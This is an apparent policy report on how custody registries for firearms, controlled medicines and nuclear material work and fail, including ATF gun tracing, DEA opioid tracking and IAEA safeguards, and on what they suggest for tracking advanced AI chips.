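# Custody registries for firearms, medicines and nuclear material, and their lessons for tracking AI chips

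## What a custody registry does and how its failures are counted

A custody registry is a set of records showing who has held a controlled item or material and when it changed hands. Governments require registries for goods that are dangerous, valuable or both. Gun dealers in the United States record the serial number and buyer of each firearm they sell. American makers and wholesalers of opioids report what they receive and ship to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Firms in the US medicine trade pass on records with each package, and pharmacies in the European Union scan a code on each prescription pack before handing it over. Nuclear plant operators report their uranium and plutonium through their governments to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

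A registry makes diversion harder to hide, but it does not physically secure anything. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item or material from an authorised holder or use to an unauthorised one. Someone who sells a registered rifle to a gang has to explain why it is missing or falsify the records.

People have long asked how well custody registries work for guns, drugs and plutonium, and the question is newer for AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. The United States bars China from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips to keep its technological edge, and US officials suspect that China is getting around the ban, according to the Associated Press article *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). A government cannot enforce such a ban, or check compliance with a treaty limiting AI development, without some idea of where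 the chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI hardware, describes a registry that would track each advanced chip from fabrication to destruction, and compares it to the accounts countries keep of nuclear material.

### One item from factory to scrap

The maker of an imaginary night-vision scope engraves the serial number 20418 on it at the factory and records the number with the model and date. Giving each item its own number is called serialization. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains in *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* that a tag is any feature that identifies a particular item, and that a serial number or bar code is the simplest kind. A number does not reveal whether someone has opened the scope and swapped its parts. To detect that, the maker would need a seal, which does not have to keep anyone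 out but must leave a permanent sign of entry.

When the maker sells the scope to a distributor, it records the shipment, with the date, the distributor's name and any export licence number. The distributor records the receipt, and the two entries should match. GS1, the organisation behind retail bar codes, publishes a common format for such entries. Traceability for All summarises the format as covering the "what, when, where, why, and how" of each event.

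A mountain rescue service then buys the scope. The distributor checks the service's licence and records its name, address and stated use, and the service adds the scope to its own inventory. Responsibility can move with the item. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme for AI chips in which the latest holder in the chain would be responsible for any diversion, which would give each company a reason to watch for it.

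The rescue service may now keep the scope for ten years without anything happening that creates a new entry. The main check in this period is reconciliation, which here means counting the scopes on the shelf, comparing them with the list, and explaining any difference. The scope is decommissioned when it wears out. A recycler crushes it and certifies the destruction, and the registry keeper marks 20418 as retired. Any later appearance of the number should raise an alert, a warning that an item or record has failed a check.

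Suppose instead that police find the scope in a smuggler's van. They can trace it through the maker's books to the distributor, and through the distributor's books to the rescue service, the last recorded holder. That gives them a good place to start asking questions, but the trace does not identify any thief, dishonest employee or unrecorded second buyer.

### How registries differ

Scopes, guns, medicine packs and AI chips suit item accounting, which means tracking things that can be counted one by one. Plutonium in solution can't be counted this way, so a plant has to weigh or measure it, which is called bulk accounting. The nuclear system uses both. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes item facilities, such as most reactors, where the material stays in intact items that inspectors can count and identify. At bulk handling facilities, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants,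 inspectors have to make their own measurements. Every measurement has some error, so the books and the measured amount rarely agree exactly. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF), and the IAEA tests whether measurement uncertainty can explain it. Counting scopes involves no measurement uncertainty, so a count that is one short means a scope is missing or someone made a mistake.

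Records may be central or dispersed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a single database for high-performance chips, holding serial numbers, ownership history, declared use and every transfer between organisations or across borders. An investigator could look up a chip in one place. American gun records stay largely with the makers and dealers, so investigators trace a gun by asking each firm in turn. When two firms keep separate books, both would have to falsify them to hide a diversion between them, but this safeguard works only if somebody compares the books. In the nuclear system, the plant operator measures and records the material, a national or regional authority reports to the IAEA, and the IAEA verifies the result independently.

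Registries also differ in when anyone checks them. An EU pharmacy checks a pack as it dispenses it, early enough to keep a bad pack from a patient. A gun trace begins only after police recover the gun, perhaps years after the diversion. Nuclear plants typically take a physical inventory once a year. For plants that process large amounts of material, the IAEA describes near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator supplies inventory data almost as it arises and inspectors can check the balance more often.

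### Five places where control fails

*The Arms Trade Treaty* (Malaret Baldo, Martinez Miralles and colleagues, 2023), a study by the UN disarmament institute UNIDIR with Conflict Armament Research and the Stimson Center, analysed more than 200 documented cases of diversion in the arms trade. It built on a United Nations (2020) typology of ammunition diversion and sorted the cases by the stage of a weapon's life, from manufacture through transfer and storage to recirculation after a conflict. For a registry, these stages reduce to five places where control can fail.

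Some items never enter the registry. A factory can make more than it declares, and old stock may predate the rules. The IAEA distinguishes the correctness of a country's declaration from its completeness, because every entry may be accurate while a whole store of material is missing. The agency set out to strengthen its methods in the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were discovered in some countries that had agreed to safeguards on all their nuclear material. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a similar problem with chips, where a developer could add older, unregistered chips to tracked ones and so push a training run past a legal threshold without the regulator knowing.

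A falsified record misstates what an item is, where it came from, who holds it or who the real buyer is. In 2001 two arms dealers obtained 3,000 Kalashnikov-pattern rifles and 2.5 million rounds of ammunition from Nicaragua. The shipping papers gave Panama as the destination, but the ship, the *Otterloo*, never stopped there. It unloaded in the Colombian port of Turbo, and the arms went to a paramilitary group. In an American chip case from 2025, smugglers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on shipments with those of a fake company, according to the Associated Press.

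Authorised holders also lose things through theft, negligence or the dishonesty of their own staff. Malaret Baldo and colleagues describe a senior security officer in Niger who stole newly acquired assault rifles from the state in 2013 and sold the rifles after chiselling off their serial numbers, which left investigators with no number to look up if they recovered one.

A registry can also fail because the real end user is not the person or company on record. The *Otterloo* dealers posed as brokers for the Panamanian National Police, using a fake purchase order and a fake end-user certificate, the document that names the final recipient of an arms sale. Nicaraguan officials failed to verify it. This kind of failure can also happen without forgery. Megaspeed, a cloud company under criminal investigation in the United States, could receive AI chips without a licence because on paper it was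 a Singapore firm. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, calls it a Chinese shell company. If that is right, a seller could have recorded the name, address and delivery accurately without identifying the real end user.

Items removed from a registry can return to circulation, and their codes can be reused. A recycler might certify a scope as crushed and then sell it, or the code from a used medicine pack might turn up on a fake. The IAEA is fairly strict about releasing material from safeguards. It can end safeguards once it determines that the material is used up, too diluted to matter or practicably irrecoverable. If it has only exempted the material, safeguards apply again when an operator wants to process it or store it with safeguarded material.

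### The leakage rate and what its numerator leaves out

The obvious measure of a registry is its leakage rate, which is the amount diverted over a stated period divided by the amount handled or held. Suppose makers sell 10,000 night-vision scopes a year, users hold 50,000, and thieves take 100 in one year. The leakage rate is 1% if measured against annual sales, or 0.2% if measured against the total stock. Sales are the better base if the scopes disappear between the factory and the user, and stock is better if they disappear while users hold them. The rates of two registries can be compared only if both use the same base.

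The numerator is the harder part. Diversion of weapons "usually takes place in obscurity", as Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament group, puts it in *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle*, and exporting states have limited means of detecting it. What goes into the numerator is therefore usually detected diversion. If the authorities notice a fraction *p* of all diversion, the observed rate is *p* times the true rate, and as a rule nobody knows *p*. Here is what happens to the example if they notice one theft in four:

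| | Against 10,000 sold that year | Against 50,000 in use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 detected thefts | 1% | 0.2% |
| 400 actual thefts | 4% | 0.8% |

An observed rate will also rise when auditors look harder and fall when they stop looking, even if the amount of theft stays the same. But a count of missing items can overstate diversion, because a missing scope may have been lost by accident or a clerk may have mistyped its number.

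Random checks help with some of this. If auditors pick 500 of the 50,000 scopes at random and cannot find one of them, their best estimate is that 100 scopes are missing, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to about 550. Even if they find all 500, some 300 others could be missing. Large diversions are much easier to catch. If a tenth of the scopes were gone, a random sample of just 50 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one missing scope. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* uses similar reasoning to suggest that random audits would probably be enough for AI chips, since a data centre for training the most advanced models needs a great many of them. However, auditors draw the sample from the registry's own list, so these audits cannot find items that were never registered.

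Case collections do not solve the problem either. The framework by Malaret Baldo and colleagues shows how diversion happens, but they state that it does not address the scale or frequency of diversion. For AI chips, even the basic count is missing. McGuire reports that when senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026, he could not or would not say how many of the company's chips had gone to Megaspeed.

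### Records, traces, alerts and diversion

Because diversion is so hard to count, officials and journalists often cite something easier, and readers take it for the same thing.

One such figure is the completeness of records, the share of items with a full and current entry. The Pentagon has to keep serial-number inventories of certain sensitive weapons that it gives to other countries. Its inspector general found that by June 2023 these inventories were overdue for 59% of such equipment in Ukraine by value, or more than $1 billion out of nearly $1.7 billion. These weapons were not necessarily lost. The military news site Task & Purpose noted that the inspectors did not examine whether any had been diverted. The inspectors wrote only that overdue inventories "may increase the risk of theft or diversion", a line quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon's aid to Ukraine poorly tracked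 and monitored despite improvements*. The war explains part of the gap, since American and Ukrainian personnel could carry out only limited inventories, even under procedures revised for a hostile environment, according to the inspector general.

The figures for Israel need the same care. Defense News (2025) reported that the Pentagon had records for 44% of the closely monitored items there in November 2024, down from 69% before the war in Gaza. Investigators attributed the drop to staff shortages and changed conditions on the ground. The Pentagon could vouch for a much smaller share of the weapons than before, but the figures don't show how many of the others, if any, had gone missing.

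Trace success is the share of traces that end at a named holder. It covers only items that someone has recovered and tried to trace, so a rifle still in a smuggler's hands is not counted. A successful trace can also mislead if the named holder is a front company.

The alert count includes every failed check, whatever the cause. A pharmacist who scans the same pack twice may set off the same warning as a criminal who has copied its code. A fall in alerts from one year to the next could therefore result from less fraud, better software or less scanning.

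All three figures can look excellent even when diversion is high. A distributor might sell 500 scopes to a front company, enter every sale on the same day and file a forged licence with each. The records would be complete, no alert would go off, and any trace would lead promptly to the recorded buyer. If annual sales were 10,000, the true leakage rate would be at least 5%.

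## Firearm tracing in the United States

The United States keeps no central record of who owns ordinary pistols, rifles and shotguns. When police want to trace one they have recovered, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) has to piece together its history from the separate records of manufacturers, importers, wholesalers and shops. ATF's National Tracing Center receives more than 600,000 trace requests a year.

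Tracing depends on two duties in the Gun Control Act of 1968. Manufacturers and importers must mark each gun with a serial number and other details, and every firm with a federal firearms licence must record each gun it acquires and each gun it passes on. Federal law does not require private owners to record their sales, so a trace usually ends at a licensed dealer's sale to a private buyer.

### From a recovered gun to its first buyer

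Suppose police find a pistol in a suspect's car. An officer sends ATF the gun's manufacturer, model, calibre and serial number, plus the importer if the gun is foreign. ATF's *National Tracing Center Overview* (2023) describes what happens next.

ATF staff first check the gun's description, because about 30% of guns are misidentified in trace requests. They can correct most of these errors themselves. Then they look for a shortcut, such as an earlier trace of the same gun, a theft report or a record from a closed dealer. If there is none, they contact the manufacturer or importer, which looks up the wholesaler that received the gun. The wholesaler names the shop, and the shop names the buyer. Each firm has 24 hours to answer, under a rule that Congress added in 1994. If a firm does not answer, ATF can order it to hand over three years of records and send new ones every month. As of 2023,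 ATF had not issued such an order since 2002.

In a trace, each firm looks up the pistol in its acquisition and disposition book. The acquisition part of an entry gives the gun's manufacturer, model, serial number, type and calibre, the date it arrived and who supplied it. The disposition part gives the date it left and the recipient's name, with an address for a private buyer or a licence number for another firm. If the disposition part is blank, the gun should still be in the shop, so an inspector can reconcile the book by comparing these open entries with the guns on the shelves.

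The last document in the chain is Form 4473, the Firearms Transaction Record, which a private buyer and the shop complete at the sale. The form is used for both the buyer's background check and later tracing, according to a notice in the Federal Register. In May 2026, ATF proposed simplifying the rules for verifying a buyer's identity and residence on the form (ATF, 2026). Simplifying those checks too far could make traces less useful, since a false name or an old address is of little help to police.

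Urgent traces can be very fast. After a gunman killed seven people at an Independence Day parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in 2022, ATF traced the gun left at the scene to Robert Crimo III, whom investigators had not known about. They arrested him within hours, according to ATF (2026). The gun-control group Giffords reports in *The Trump Administration Is Making It Harder to Solve Gun Crimes* that ATF aims to answer routine requests within a week but now needs nearly two, which Giffords blames on a growing workload and shrinking resources.

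### The records of closed dealers

A dispersed registry loses records if firms discard them when they close. To prevent this, American law requires a dealer that closes without a successor to send its records to ATF within 30 days. If another licensed firm takes over the business, that firm receives the records.

In June 2025 ATF held about 1.3 billion images of closed dealers' records in its archive and was receiving another 6.8 million records a month, according to its *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). In 2021 staff had a backlog of 47 million pages. ATF used closed dealers' records to complete 46% of trace requests in 2022 and 2023, according to its *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*. American gun tracing is therefore less dispersed than it looks, because almost half of it relies on a central archive that ATF may search only in limited ways.

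In May 2026 ATF proposed to destroy closed dealers' records either 20 or 30 years after receiving them, and to let working dealers destroy their own sales records after the same period. Since 2022 dealers have had to keep these records for as long as they stay in business. ATF estimates that 500 million of the images in its archive are more than 20 years old, and argues that police need them less and less. In fiscal year 2024, 49,920 of 464,325 successful traces, or 11%, used records more than 20 years old, and 29,377 used records more than 30 years old.

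Those figures suggest that a 20-year limit could have prevented up to roughly 50,000 successful traces that year, and a 30-year limit up to roughly 29,000. The actual losses would probably be smaller, because ATF would measure the limit from the day it received a closed dealer's records, which may be long after the sale. ATF seems to have made an error in comparing the two options. It says the longer limit would allow almost 10,000 additional traces, but the difference between its two totals is about 20,500.

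ATF also points out that before 2022, when dealers could already destroy records after 20 years, few traces failed because a dealer had done so. In fiscal year 2021, it closed only 1,349 of 528,058 traces for that reason. This is good evidence that the rule did little harm when applied to dealers still in business, but much weaker evidence that destroying ATF's own archive would do little harm, because ATF was then keeping every closed dealer's records indefinitely.

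Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control group, opposes the plan in its *Comment on Proposed Rule on "Firearm Records Retention Periods"* (2026). Parsons (2026) objects in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, an article for the group's news site, that a small percentage of traces is still a large number of crimes. She adds that manufacturers could destroy their sales records too, leaving no clue to where an old gun went after the factory.

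### The dispute over a central registry

Congress has repeatedly restricted ATF's use of gun records. Every year from fiscal year 1979, it barred the agency from spending money to consolidate or centralise dealers' records, and in 2012 it made the bar permanent. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 prohibits a federal registry of guns, gun owners or gun sales. Since 2003, budget provisions known as the Tiahrt Amendments have allowed only law enforcement to access trace data.

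These laws explain why ATF stores closed dealers' records as images that its staff cannot search by a person's name or through character recognition. Parsons writes that staff can search the records by serial number. An investigator can therefore find out who bought a particular pistol, but not which guns a particular person has bought.

Supporters of the limits fear that a list of gun owners would eventually help a government confiscate guns. Parsons, who thinks this fear is unfounded, reports that the National Rifle Association and Gun Owners of America continue to warn of a registry even though four provisions of federal law forbid one. A separate privacy argument is that most people in dealers' records are lawful buyers who are not suspected of anything, and an agency that holds their details might misuse them. Representative Clay Higgins accused ATF of "improper treatment of Tiahrt-protected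 data" in a statement that the House Oversight Committee published as *Higgins Opens Hearing on Privacy Protections and the Second Amendment*.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined ATF's databases in 2016. According to ATF, GAO found the archive of records from closed dealers lawful. GAO also concluded that ATF had not always complied with the spending restriction and needed to follow its own policies more closely. A 2025 bill in Congress would require ATF to destroy the whole archive.

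Investigators object to the limits mostly because they slow traces and restrict what can be searched. Mone (2023), in *ATF handcuffed by archaic records system*, attributes the agency's reliance on paper records to the 1986 ban. With a central database, staff could look up a serial number once instead of contacting several firms in turn. If they could also search by name, they could see whether someone who bought one recovered gun had bought thirty others at different shops. Name searches would be much more useful against traffickers, but gun owners also have the most reason to worry about them.

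A central database can also have gaps. After a gunman killed eleven people in Los Angeles County in January 2023, police looked up a recovered firearm in California's state system and found nothing, but an ATF trace then identified the suspect.

Through a scheme called NTC Connect, large manufacturers, importers and wholesalers let ATF search their electronic sales records by serial number at any hour. ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that the data stay with the firm. ATF used the scheme more than 310,000 times in 2021. The scheme is a partial compromise that gives tracing staff much of the speed of a central registry without a list of owners. However, firms join voluntarily, and investigators cannot use it to search by name.

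### How often traces succeed

In October 2026 ATF reported that roughly 75% of trace requests yield a lead that police can use. In its older studies, the share of guns traced to a purchaser was 74.7% in 2017, 79.5% in 2021 and 79.8% in 2023. These figures almost certainly cover different sets of guns, so the lower 2026 figure doesn't necessarily mean that tracing has become less successful since 2023.

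The older series covers guns recovered in the United States and its territories. Police submitted 515,121 of these guns for tracing in 2023, and ATF processed 654,064 requests in all that year, including those from foreign police. Foreign requests succeed less often. ATF traced only 36% of the guns recovered in Mexico in 2022 and 2023 to a purchaser in the United States. ATF's October leaflet does not define a "lead", but the term probably means a named purchaser, with leads counted as a share of all requests, because ATF completed 464,325 of its 614,995 traces (75.5%) to a purchaser in fiscal year 2024.

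ATF has published a third, higher figure, a completion rate of 84% for 2021. This rate counts a trace as complete once ATF confirms the manufacturer or importer, which may not help a detective find a suspect.

Police submitted 1,922,577 guns to ATF for tracing between 2017 and 2021. ATF could not identify a purchaser for 439,716 of them, according to its report *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024).

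| Reason for failure | Guns | Share of all traces | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police gave incomplete or invalid details | 137,765 | 7.2% | 31% |
| Dealer had no record of the gun | 95,395 | 5.0% | 22% |
| Gun made before 1968 or too old to trace | 65,945 | 3.4% | 15% |
| Serial number partial, incomplete or obliterated | 48,601 | 2.5% | 11% |
| Trace led to a government body, police or the military | 25,904 | 1.3% | 6% |
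| Other | 66,106 | 3.4% | 15% |

Many of these are not failures of record-keeping. The most common cause is a poor description of the gun by the police, and a trace that leads to a police department has reached a known holder. The second row reflects worst on the registry, because for one traced gun in twenty, the trail reached a dealer that had no entry for it. Lawful destruction of old records cannot explain much of this, since there were about 19,000 such cases a year and ATF attributed only 1,349 failures to destroyed records in fiscal year 2021. Careless bookkeeping, unreported losses and off-the-books sales could all produce a missing entry, and ATF's figures do not separate them.

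These percentages do not describe crime guns in general. ATF warns in its *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* that police trace only some of the guns used in crimes and also trace some that were not.

### After the first sale

Even a perfect trace identifies only the last buyer in a dealer's records. The gun may since have changed hands several times through private sales, gifts or thefts. If an owner sells it back to a dealer, it enters the records again, and ATF may be able to name a later buyer.

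In 2022 and 2023, the person found with the gun was its recorded purchaser in only 13% of the cases that ATF traced to a purchaser. It was someone else in 56%, and police had not linked anyone to the gun in the remaining 31%. When police had linked someone to the gun, that person was the purchaser in fewer than one case in five. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, ATF traced the rifle to its original purchaser, but agents needed additional intelligence to identify the gunman, Thomas Matthew Crooks.

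Some private sellers ask a dealer to run a background check on the buyer, and the dealer may use a Form 4473 to do so. ATF has proposed that dealers be required to keep these forms for only 90 days in most cases, because it worries that longer storage would discourage people from requesting checks. A longer retention period would extend the registry past the first sale, but if it discouraged voluntary checks, more guns might reach people barred from owning them.

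The time between a gun's last recorded sale and its recovery gives some idea of how it reached a criminal. ATF calls this time-to-crime and treats anything under three years as a possible sign of trafficking. The median fell from 4.2 years in 2017 to 2.1 in 2021, then rose to 2.9 in 2023. Of the guns traced in 2023, police had recovered 49% within three years of sale. Trafficking may not explain all of the fall in the median. Dealers sold about 20.5 million guns in 2020, up from 12.4 million in 2019, and so many new guns would lower the median even if traffickers' behavior had not changed.

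ATF has a better test that accounts for sales volumes. If thieves supplied most crime guns, the ages of those guns should roughly match the ages of guns in general, since a burglar takes whatever is in the house. Guns sold in 2022 made up 6.7% of all sales from 2003 to 2022 but 22% of the traced guns from that period that police recovered in 2023. ATF concludes that guns diverted without theft are a prominent source of crime guns. The test relies on two approximations, that thieves take old and new guns alike and that old guns are still around to steal. These would have to be badly wrong to account for a threefold gap.

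### Straw purchases

Some of the new guns reach criminals through straw purchases, in which one person buys a gun for another while posing as the real buyer. The straw purchaser can show genuine identification and pass the background check. The name, address and serial number on Form 4473 may all be correct, but the form is still falsified because it misstates who the gun is for. Shell companies that buy AI chips for a hidden customer exploit the same weakness.

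In an Atlanta case from 2023, a dealer reported suspicious bulk purchases of military-style weapons by young men paying cash. Investigators traced about 116 guns during the inquiry, which led them to other dealers and straw purchasers, and then to an organisation smuggling weapons to Mexican cartels. Prosecutors charged nine people, including the leader, who was running the operation from a Georgia state prison. Investigators needed the forms and books to connect the purchases, but the case began with the dealer's report.

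Dealers also have to file a report when someone buys two or more handguns within five business days. These reports are the closest thing to an automatic alert in ordinary gun sales. In 2021 dealers reported 669,111 such transactions, covering 1.54 million guns. Guns from multiple sales made up nearly 10% of the guns ATF traced to a purchaser in 2022 and 2023, or about 40,000 a year. The great majority of reports therefore probably never lead to a recovered crime gun. ATF keeps the buyers' names in its tracing system for only two years unless a trace links them to a criminal investigation.

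Nobody knows how many straw purchases go undetected. ATF has studied 9,708 trafficking investigations that began between 2017 and 2021, but that number can't be determined from known cases, for the same reasons that apply to arms diversion generally.

### Thefts, altered numbers and home-made guns

Thefts from dealers are easier to count, because a dealer must report a stolen or missing gun within 48 hours of discovering the loss. Between 2000 and 2021 dealers reported 472,820 guns missing from their stock, or about 21,500 a year. They also reported 53,331 stolen or lost in interstate shipment. Estimated sales averaged at least 11.75 million guns a year between 2003 and 2022, so known losses from dealers' stock equal about 0.2% of annual sales. The count of missing guns probably includes some bookkeeping mistakes and omits losses that dealers failed to notice or report.

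Thefts and losses from dealers seem to supply few crime guns. ATF linked 14,605 of the guns traced from 2017 to 2021, or 0.8%, to reports of theft or loss from dealers or shipments. Most gun theft is from private owners, whose losses do not appear in dealers' books.

Inspections are the main way to find losses that a dealer has not reported. Federal law generally limits ATF to one routine inspection of a dealer in any 12 months, and the agency inspects only a small minority of licence holders each year. There were 128,960 active licences in fiscal year 2024, so inspecting every licence holder annually would require more than 500 inspections every working day. This is likely to become harder to achieve. Giffords reports that the Trump administration has announced plans to eliminate nearly 1,500 ATF positions and proposed cutting the agency's budget by $400 million.

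Criminals can block a trace at its first step by removing the gun's serial number. In 2021 ATF received 9,362 trace requests for guns with obliterated numbers, 1.7% of the total, and traced 23% of them successfully. Forensic examiners can sometimes recover enough of a number to continue, but the success rate was 34% in 2000 and has been below 30% every year since 2009.

Privately made firearms, often called ghost guns, may never have had a valid serial number. People assemble them at home from parts or kits, and the finished gun can have no markings or markings copied from another gun. Police submitted 1,629 suspected examples for tracing in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021. Everytown (2026) uses ATF data to give a total of 92,702 for 2017 to 2023, and describes this as 4% of all crime guns recovered and traced. That percentage looks slightly too high, because police submitted 2,959,257 guns for tracing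 in that period, which makes the share 3.1%. The share is 4% only if the total is divided by the 2,307,686 guns that ATF traced to a purchaser, and few home-made guns could be among those.

The true share may still be higher than either figure. ATF believes that its data significantly undercount privately made guns, because police have only recently begun to learn how to recognise them and sometimes mistake a false marking for a real serial number. This training also makes the trend hard to interpret, since the steep rise after 2017 reflects both more criminal use and more officers knowing that ATF will accept these guns for tracing. *ATF Changes in 2025*, a guide for dealers from the record-keeping software company FastBound, says that a 2022 rule widened the serial-number requirements. The rule could not add serial numbers to guns that people had already made and kept.

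### The central registry for machine guns and silencers

The United States has a central registry for a small class of weapons. The National Firearms Act of 1934 covers machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and certain other weapons. ATF records the registered owner of each one and must approve a transfer, including a private sale, before the new owner takes possession. The system is structured more like the European Union's central repositories for medicine packs than like ordinary gun tracing. If everyone complies, the registry shows the current owner of a silencer, whereas the trace of a pistol may end with someone who sold it ten years ago.

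Central records can still be wrong. The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the registry in 2007 and found that ATF staff processed applications and entered data inconsistently, which led to errors in the records. Such errors can do more harm than a missing dealer record, which may deprive police of a lead. Possessing an unregistered machine gun is a crime, so a lost registration can make a lawful owner look like a criminal. The owner's copy of the approved paperwork is then an important safeguard, because it is a second record that ATF staff did not create alone.

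The registry also depends on owners believing that the government will enforce it. According to FastBound, the $200 tax on machine guns remains, but the tax on silencers and short-barrelled weapons ended in 2026, though they must still be registered. *Suppressing the Second Amendment* (Govly, 2026), a summary of a congressional hearing, reports that the Justice Department was still defending registration for silencers in September 2026. Yet *ATF Director Courts the Firearms Industry in Series of Interviews* (Fedeli, 2026) reports that ATF's director, Robert Cekada, spent part of October defending a policy of "nonenforcement" under the Act. If owners stop registering weapons or reporting transfers in response, existing entries will go out of date, and ATF will have no easy way to tell which ones.

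## How the DEA tracks controlled substances

American gun tracing follows individually numbered items through scattered records. For opioids and other controlled drugs, the DEA instead keeps a central database of how much each firm ships to each customer, but it cannot use the database to follow a particular bottle. The database held detailed records of the shipments that fed the prescription opioid epidemic, yet those shipments kept growing for years.

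The DEA's powers come from the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin, have no accepted medical use under US law. Schedule II covers medicines with a high risk of abuse, including oxycodone, hydrocodone, fentanyl and the amphetamines that doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The Act set up a closed distribution system, in which nearly everyone who handles a controlled drug must register with the DEA and may supply it only to other registrants or to patients.

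### From the factory to the patient

A company that wants to make oxycodone tablets has to register with DEA, and so do the wholesaler that buys the tablets, the pharmacy that dispenses them and the doctor who prescribes them. Registration works like a licence, which DEA can suspend or revoke. Patients do not register, so the closed system ends when the pharmacy hands over the tablets.

The company also needs a quota. Each year the DEA sets an aggregate production quota for every Schedule I and II drug, the total weight that all American manufacturers may produce. It then divides this total among firms, giving manufacturing quotas to those that make the active ingredient and procurement quotas to those that buy it to make tablets. American gun law does not cap production in this way.

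When a pharmacy or wholesaler orders a Schedule II drug, it fills in DEA Form 222 or an electronic equivalent. The buyer enters the drug and the quantity, the supplier adds what it shipped and when, and the buyer notes what arrived. Both sides keep their records for two years, so an inspector can compare them. Drugs in the less restricted schedules need only an ordinary invoice.

Every registrant must take inventory at least once every two years. An inspector can start from one inventory, add receipts, subtract sales and reported losses, and compare the result with what is on the shelf. But a dishonest employee could steal small amounts for months before a required count. Nuclear plants usually take inventory once a year.

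Counting is harder in a factory, where the drug is still a powder or a solution and some of it is lost in processing. The DEA's notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes a January 2025 inspection of a pharmaceutical company, where investigators found a significant quantity of oxycodone medicines missing from various stages of production. The DEA fined the company, which gave up its registration.

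Registrants must notify the DEA in writing of any theft or significant loss within one business day of discovering it, and file a detailed report within 45 days. They have some discretion over what counts as significant. Manufacturers and distributors must also run a system to detect suspicious orders, and must report those orders to the DEA. The regulations describe suspicious orders as those of unusual size, unusual frequency or a pattern that departs substantially from the normal one. This duty conflicts with a distributor's commercial interests, because complying means reporting a customer and probably losing a sale.

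### What the central database records

The DEA's central database is the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). Manufacturers and distributors use it to report their transactions in Schedule I and II drugs, Schedule III narcotics and a few other substances. A typical entry gives the seller, buyer, product, quantity and date.

ARCOS would show, for example, that a wholesaler shipped 10,000 oxycodone tablets to a pharmacy on 3 March. If police later found a bottle of the same tablets in a dealer's flat, they could use ARCOS to list the pharmacies that had bought that product, but not to identify which one had handled the bottle. Package serial numbers belong to a separate system under a different law.

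ARCOS is still useful for spotting unusual customers. An analyst can compare a pharmacy's purchases with those of similar pharmacies or with the size of the local population, and can add up its purchases from several distributors, which may not know about one another. For most shipments between manufacturers and wholesalers, both sides report, so the DEA can check one report against the other.

That check stops at the pharmacy because pharmacies do not report their sales to ARCOS. They instead enter each prescription in a state database called a prescription drug monitoring programme (PDMP), along with the names of the patient and prescriber. In principle, DEA could take what a pharmacy received according to ARCOS, subtract what it dispensed according to the PDMP, and ask the pharmacy to show it the remainder. But the states own the PDMP data. When DEA asked them for summary figures in April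 2025, 31 states and three territories had replied by July.

### How DEA sets quotas

DEA must weigh seven factors when it sets the quotas, including past sales, stocks, projected demand, information from health agencies and the extent of diversion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supplies an estimate of medical need. DEA's slides on the process add details such as each manufacturer's historical market share and production losses.

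For fentanyl, oxycodone, hydrocodone, oxymorphone and hydromorphone, DEA must also estimate how much of each drug is diverted and then reduce that drug's quota by an amount the agency considers appropriate, according to the federal regulations in the eCFR (2023).

The quotas are controversial because patients need these drugs. DEA received 5,044 comments on its proposals for 2026, many from people with chronic pain who said they had to visit several pharmacies to fill a prescription. The agency replied that the FDA listed no national shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone, and that shortages can have causes outside its control, such as manufacturing problems. *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move* (Anson, 2026), a news report for pain patients, puts the 2026 cut to oxycodone at over 6%.

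Wosinska and Graham (2026) note in a Brookings Institution report that the FDA listed injectable morphine, fentanyl and hydromorphone in shortage, and they call quotas "a blunt instrument". DEA responds that injectable products use less than 5% of the relevant quotas, so raising a quota would not usually help. That argument is reasonable for the national total, but a particular manufacturer could still run out of its own allocation. DEA did adjust the quotas for hydromorphone and three stimulants in November 2026.

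### The official estimate of diversion

The annual quota notices include an official estimate of how much of a controlled good is diverted, which is rare in this field. The estimates below come from DEA's proposal for 2026, and the quotas come from the final order, *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (January 2026). The quotas for oxycodone and hydrocodone exclude material that manufacturers turn into other drugs.

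| Drug | Estimated diversion (g) | Initial 2026 quota (g) | Diversion as share of quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxycodone | 346,797 | 50,237,652 | 0.69% |
| Hydrocodone | 143,421 | 26,978,077 | 0.53% |
| Fentanyl | 105 | 731,236 | 0.014% |

For oxycodone, the calculation is 346,797 ÷ 50,237,652 = 0.0069. These are the latest full set of final quotas, since DEA (2026) only proposed its 2027 quotas in November and proposed further changes to the 2026 quotas later that month.

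The low leakage rate, less than 1%, is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, which the DEA makes by adding two very different numbers.

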